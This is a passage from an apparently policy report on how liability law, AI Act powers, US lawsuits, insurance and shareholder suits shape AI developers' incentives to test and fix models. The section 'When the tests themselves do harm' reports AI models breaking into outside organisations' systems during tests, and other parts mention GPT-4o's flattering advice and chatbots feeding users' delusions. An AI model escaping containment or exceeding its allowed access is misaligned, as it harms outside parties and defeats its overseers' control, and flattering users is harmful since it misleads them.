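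Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training their own model on its answers. This is called distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of Anthropic's Fable model, according to Forkast. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* gives distillation as a possible explanation for K3's relatively weak results in hacking and mathematics, and reports that many American supporters of open weights consider it legitimate.

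This is only circumstantial evidence about K3. Moonshot also had little time to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them, because Fable 5 had been on general sale for less than three weeks in total when K3 launched. But if a rival does distil a model, rolling back or suspending the original later does not remove what the rival's model has learned. If the rival then publishes its weights, some of the hosted model's abilities become permanently available without the hosted model's safeguards.

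Harm to people is often just as permanent. Switching off Grok's image tool could not have retrieved the sexualised images already made, and OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o did not reverse decisions users had made on the flattering version's advice.

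## Laws, lawsuits and insurance that set developers' exposure

The law may make a developer pay for harm its model has done, even if the developer cannot undo that harm. Europe is about to apply much stricter liability rules to software, and American courts are hearing the first large group of lawsuits over chatbots. How much a developer can expect to pay depends mostly on which harms the rules cover and whether victims can prove their case.

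### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products that reach the EU market on or after December 9, 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on that day under neither set of rules, since the old rules cover only products supplied before then. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the date. The directive works through national laws, so victims may have to wait for their new rights in any country that misses the deadline for passing them.

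Under the directive, "product" includes software, and the recitals (the explanatory text before the articles) extend this to software used over the internet. A chatbot is therefore almost certainly a product in Europe. It is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, however careful its developer was.

The victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court must presume the product was defective if the developer fails to hand over relevant evidence. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. These presumptions could help people harmed by hosted models, since the developer has most of the records.

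#### Updates and faults that nobody could have found

Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. A software maker loses this defence if it still controls the product and the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of a necessary safety update. If OpenAI released an update in 2027 like the one that made GPT-4o flattering, it could not defend itself by showing that the version it first launched was safe. Developers of hosted models therefore have a reason both to test each new version and to repair faults quickly.

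The developer also escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. For a product under the maker's control, knowledge gained after launch seems to count too, so the defence weakens as researchers learn more. The defence depends on what anyone could have found, so not looking doesn't help the developer. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery before its April 2025 update and could have tested for it, so this defence would probably have failed. EU countries may keep existing laws that remove the defence, and may remove it for further types of product if they can justify doing so.

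Under the directive, courts must take a recall into account when they decide whether a product was defective, whereas the American Rule 407 limits the use of later safety measures as evidence. But a court may not find a product defective merely because a better version or an update has appeared. A developer that fears lawsuits therefore has a reason to repair a model with an ordinary update instead of announcing a recall, even when a public warning would help users more.

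#### Which losses count

Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the loss of personal data files, but not for purely financial losses. If a criminal used an AI model to defraud someone of their savings or hack a company's computers, the victim would have to rely on other national law.

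Suppose a fault does $1 billion of harm, with $400 million in injuries and $600 million in fraud losses. If every injured person won in full, the developer would pay 40 percent of the total. In the original example, the firm would test for one more month if it bore at least a third of the harm, so 40 percent would be enough. If only half of the injured people won, the share would fall to 20 percent and the firm would launch at once.

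The directive does help outsiders in one respect, because it does not reduce a developer's liability when someone else, such as a criminal user, contributed to the damage. The victim would still have to show that the model was defective, and a court may not consider a model defective just because a criminal can misuse it.

#### Published weights

The directive exempts free and open-source software only if its supply is not part of a commercial activity. A volunteer who shares a small model is therefore exempt, but a company that publishes weights to attract paying customers to its hosted version probably isn't, although no court has decided such a case. Some licences may also be too restrictive to count as open-source.

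It is also unclear how long a developer "controls" a model that others have downloaded. The definition of control includes being able to supply updates, and a developer can publish corrected weights but cannot install them on other people's machines. If control ends at download, a court would judge the model as it was at release, so the developer would have a strong reason to test beforehand and little reason to help afterwards. If control continues, failing to publish a correction could itself make the developer liable.

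People who substantially modify a model outside the developer's control and then supply it commercially count as manufacturers. The original developer can still be liable for defects the model already had. But if the modified model causes harm because someone removed its safeguards, the parties would probably dispute whether weak safeguards were an original defect. A victim may also find it hard to collect from a foreign developer. The directive allows claims against importers and some other businesses in the supply chain, but an anonymous download may involve none of them.

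### The AI Act's power to order a recall

The AI Act lets the European Commission intervene before a model hurts anyone. According to the Commission, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before it does, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may open a "structured dialogue" with the company, according to the AI Act Service Desk's copy of Article 93. A developer that ignores the Commission's request risks a fine.

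Since August 2026, fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's annualised revenue of $65 billion in July, 3 percent would be $1.95 billion. The actual maximum would be lower because the law uses turnover from the previous financial year and Anthropic is growing fast.

Even so, such a fine is large compared with the cost of delay. Fable 5 would have earned an estimated $200 million to $390 million in the 19 days it was unavailable. Losing that whole amount to a delay of the same length would be worthwhile if the extra tests reduced the chance of a $1.95 billion fine by 10 to 20 percentage points. But the Commission has not yet fined a developer under these powers, so companies can only guess how likely a maximum fine is.

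The recall power covers published weights in principle. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* shows that supplying a model free of charge still counts as putting it on the market if it is part of a commercial activity. Because the Act defines a recall by its aim, a developer might comply by removing the official files and asking hosting companies to do the same, even though private copies would remain. The recall power therefore encourages correction mainly for hosted models, while the duty to assess risks gives all these developers a reason to test.

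Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, warns that even with hosted models, a company can say it has shut one down and switch to another (quoted in Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). An order against one model would then do little if its replacement had the same fault.

### When the tests themselves do harm

Testing AI models before release can harm outsiders, though the economic models in this field usually assume that an extra month of testing does not. In the summer of 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet during tests. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's broke into the systems of three organisations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a test.

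The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the Act therefore doesn't cover incidents at that stage. The Commission, however, told Soares that developers' duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, says there is no clear consensus, because the Act mainly regulates products on the market.

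The European Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. In public, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' answers to its questions.

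The duty to report incidents has a similar gap. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Soares notes that OpenAI had already failed to submit a required report about a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

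If the exemption covers these incidents, the AI Act gives developers no reason to contain dangerous tests properly. If it doesn't, fines will make some tests more expensive, and a cautious company might skip the tests most likely to reveal a model's hacking ability. The Commission could reduce this problem by penalizing poor containment rather than testing itself. Pandit suggests that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until its developer fixes the safety problem.

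The Product Liability Directive would not help the victims in these cases much. A manufacturer has a complete defence if it has not yet put the product on the market or into service, and the victims were organisations, which cannot claim under the directive.

### American lawsuits over chatbots

In the United States, a developer's liability for harm caused by its chatbot often depends first on whether the chatbot is a product or a service. The developer may be strictly liable if it is a product, while victims generally have to prove negligence if it is a service. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that courts have usually treated software as a service.

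Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot in 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that the court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned its design features.

The judge said only that she was not prepared to call chatbot output speech at that stage, though the Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, describes the ruling as a finding that such output is not protected speech. In January 2026 the company and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. No jury heard the case and no higher court reviewed the ruling, so it is a useful precedent for other plaintiffs but does not bind California's courts.

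In the most important California case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son died by suicide. They allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned GPT-4o safety tests into one week to launch a day before a Google event. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says the chatbot directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk for years before using it.

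On February 3, 2026, a judge combined *Raine* with 11 other cases and paused them all until they had a trial judge (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported combining the cases, but the Raines opposed it. By December there were 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and OpenAI was still arguing that ChatGPT is a service.

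More than 15 months after the Raines sued, the central legal question remained open. At the current pace, developers can release and replace several generations of models before a court rules on one. A manager deciding on next month's launch may give little weight to damages that could be years away.

Even if OpenAI wins the argument about what counts as a product, it could still lose the cases on negligence. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes how a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 for designing features that harmed young users. In a negligence case, the jury would decide whether OpenAI took reasonable care, so its testing records would matter more than under strict liability. Under strict liability, developers benefit from both better testing and faster correction, since either reduces the harm. In negligence cases, they benefit from taking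 the steps a court considers reasonable, which could include withdrawing a model once warnings arrive.

#### Victims who never used the model

Two cases concern harm to people other than the user. In one, part of the combined proceedings, First County Bank is suing on behalf of the estate of a woman killed by her son, and argues that ChatGPT fed his delusions. In the other, a woman is suing OpenAI over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn.

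If the plaintiffs win cases like these, developers will have to pay for more of the harm to strangers. Neither customers nor share prices seem to make them do so. But most fraud is much harder to connect to a model than a violent crime with a chat history, so even favourable rulings might do little for fraud victims.

OpenAI also has to defend similar claims in more than one court system. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause *Lyons v. OpenAI* in favour of the California proceedings, because he had "substantial doubt" that they would resolve everything (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

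#### Lawsuits over what a company says about safety

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida had done so in June (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly accuse it of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful, and of rushing from one release to the next with too little testing. Iowa has added a separate claim about OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents. No court has ruled on these accusations.

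Many state consumer laws set a penalty for each violation, so the total can be very large. Arizona's law allows up to $10,000 per wilful violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 100,000 users, the maximum would be $1 billion. The states also don't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death to show that a safety claim was false.

A company can avoid this kind of liability by testing enough to support its claims or by claiming less. Claiming less is cheaper but does not improve safety. These lawsuits therefore give companies the most reason to test when customers insist on hearing about the testing.

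### State and federal rules for frontier models

California's frontier-model law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety plan, follow it, and report on their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or an authority within 24 hours if the incident puts lives in imminent danger. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025.

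SB 53 encourages testing before release by making the results public, and its reporting duty gives developers some reason to correct faults. But a company chooses much of what goes into its own plan, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In the original example, a month's delay for testing cost $20 million, so a developer that broke its promise to run the tests could pay the full penalty for one violation and still save $19 million. The law also does not cover dangerous models trained with less computing than the threshold.

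Congress has considered both stronger liability and fewer state rules. The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court. This would settle OpenAI's main argument for future cases. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. But an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and the attorneys general brought their cases against OpenAI ten months after the order.

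Another executive order, in June 2026, called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licence, but the government suspended Fable 5 that month, and an October article in the legal publication Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. Early access gives developers a reason to test before release, especially for dangers that worry the government. The incentive would work better if developers knew which results would delay a release, but in November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

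### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Some proposals would reduce this uncertainty by protecting developers from some lawsuits in exchange for meeting safety standards. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the technology policy analyst Dean Ball, proposes that the government license private bodies to set these standards and check whether developers meet them. Joining would be voluntary, but a certified developer could not be sued for harm that users caused by misusing its model. If the government revoked a certifier's licence for doing its job badly, all the developers it had certified would lose their protection.

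One advantage of the proposal is that a developer would know before launch what it had to do, rather than learning years later from a jury what care was reasonable. Another is that specialist certifiers could update their standards faster than a legislature could.

The main objection is that developers would choose and pay their certifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies in a similar position gave high ratings to many bonds that later failed. The threat of losing its licence might keep a certifier from being too lenient, but the government would need enough expertise to notice bad work, and it might hesitate to revoke a licence if that removed protection from several large companies at once.

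If certification barred lawsuits over misuse, people harmed by misuse would lose their claims, and developers would have less reason to look for new dangers once certified. The evidence from medical devices offers little reassurance, because the companies that gained protection after *Riegel v. Medtronic* had already submitted clinical evidence to a public regulator, and AI has no equally well-established tests. This protection would reward testing before release, but it would reward correction only if developers had to keep monitoring and repairing their models to stay certified. Letting certification help a developer's defence without ending the case would preserve more of the incentive to find and correct problems after release.

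### What insurers will cover

Insurers have been limiting how much AI risk they take on. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced generative AI exclusions that insurers can add to the general liability policies ordinary businesses buy. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion.

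Insurers most fear a fault that hits many customers at once, because they normally rely on most customers not having accidents at the same time. An insurer can survive one $400 million claim more easily than 10,000 claims of $1 million each, $10 billion in total, that arrive in the same week because every customer used the same model.

Some insurance for AI risks is still available, but most of it is for businesses that build on AI, not for the companies that develop frontier models. Munich Re insures businesses against certain AI errors, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, offers up to $50 million of cover for AI agents that pass an audit against its own standard. Requiring an audit encourages testing before use, and regular audits also encourage the correction of faults found later.

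The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, though one source put the amount lower. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered setting aside investors' money to settle claims. A company that pays its own claims has more reason to test than a fully insured one, if it has the money to pay them.

Insurance exclusions may also affect developers indirectly. A hospital that cannot insure itself against a chatbot's mistakes may demand that the developer cover its losses or show better test results. It can do this when it buys a hosted model under contract, but if it downloads free weights, it usually has no seller to negotiate with.

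### Shareholders and the largest possible losses

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 also exposed it to investor lawsuits. Under American law, investors who buy shares in a public offering can claim compensation if the company's filing misstated or left out something important. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. If a company sold $20 billion of shares and the price fell by a quarter when an undisclosed safety problem came out, investors could seek up to $5 billion, more than twice the estimated $1.95 billion fine under the AI Act.

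Besides warning of further government orders, Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing that it had reached the threshold in its own safety policy for AI that speeds up research. Such statements inform investors and protect the company, because shareholders cannot easily claim it hid a risk it described. Securities law therefore rewards honest disclosure more directly than safety, since a company could comply by admitting that its testing is weak.

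In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. This is the largest payment an AI developer has agreed to so far, and it was unrelated to safety tests. The next table compares that settlement and other sums with two levels of harm. The lower, $1 billion, is the amount of damage from a single incident that SB 53 treats as catastrophic. The higher, $160 billion, is 1 percent of what the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States ($16 trillion).

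| Possible payment | Amount | Share of $1 billion in harm | Share of $160 billion in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's maximum penalty for one violation | $1 million | 0.1% | 0.0006% |
| OpenAI's reported insurance | $300 million | 30% | 0.2% |
| Anthropic's settlement with authors | $1.5 billion | 150% | 0.9% |
| Maximum EU fine on revenue of $65 billion | $1.95 billion | 195% | 1.2% |

Damages could be much higher than any of these sums, since the new EU directive sets no cap and does not let countries add one. The biggest developers could pay for a $1 billion disaster many times over, but they will mostly escape paying for harm on that scale because victims cannot trace the damage or the law excludes it. For a pandemic, the developer's assets could run out long before it had paid everyone.

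The nuclear industry had the same problem, and American law makes each operator buy $500 million of insurance per site and promise to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. The insurance and the fund together provide about $16 billion. Because every operator would pay for another's accident, each has a reason to care about the others' safety. Frontier developers could create a similar fund, but $16 billion would cover only a tenth of the $160 billion in the table.
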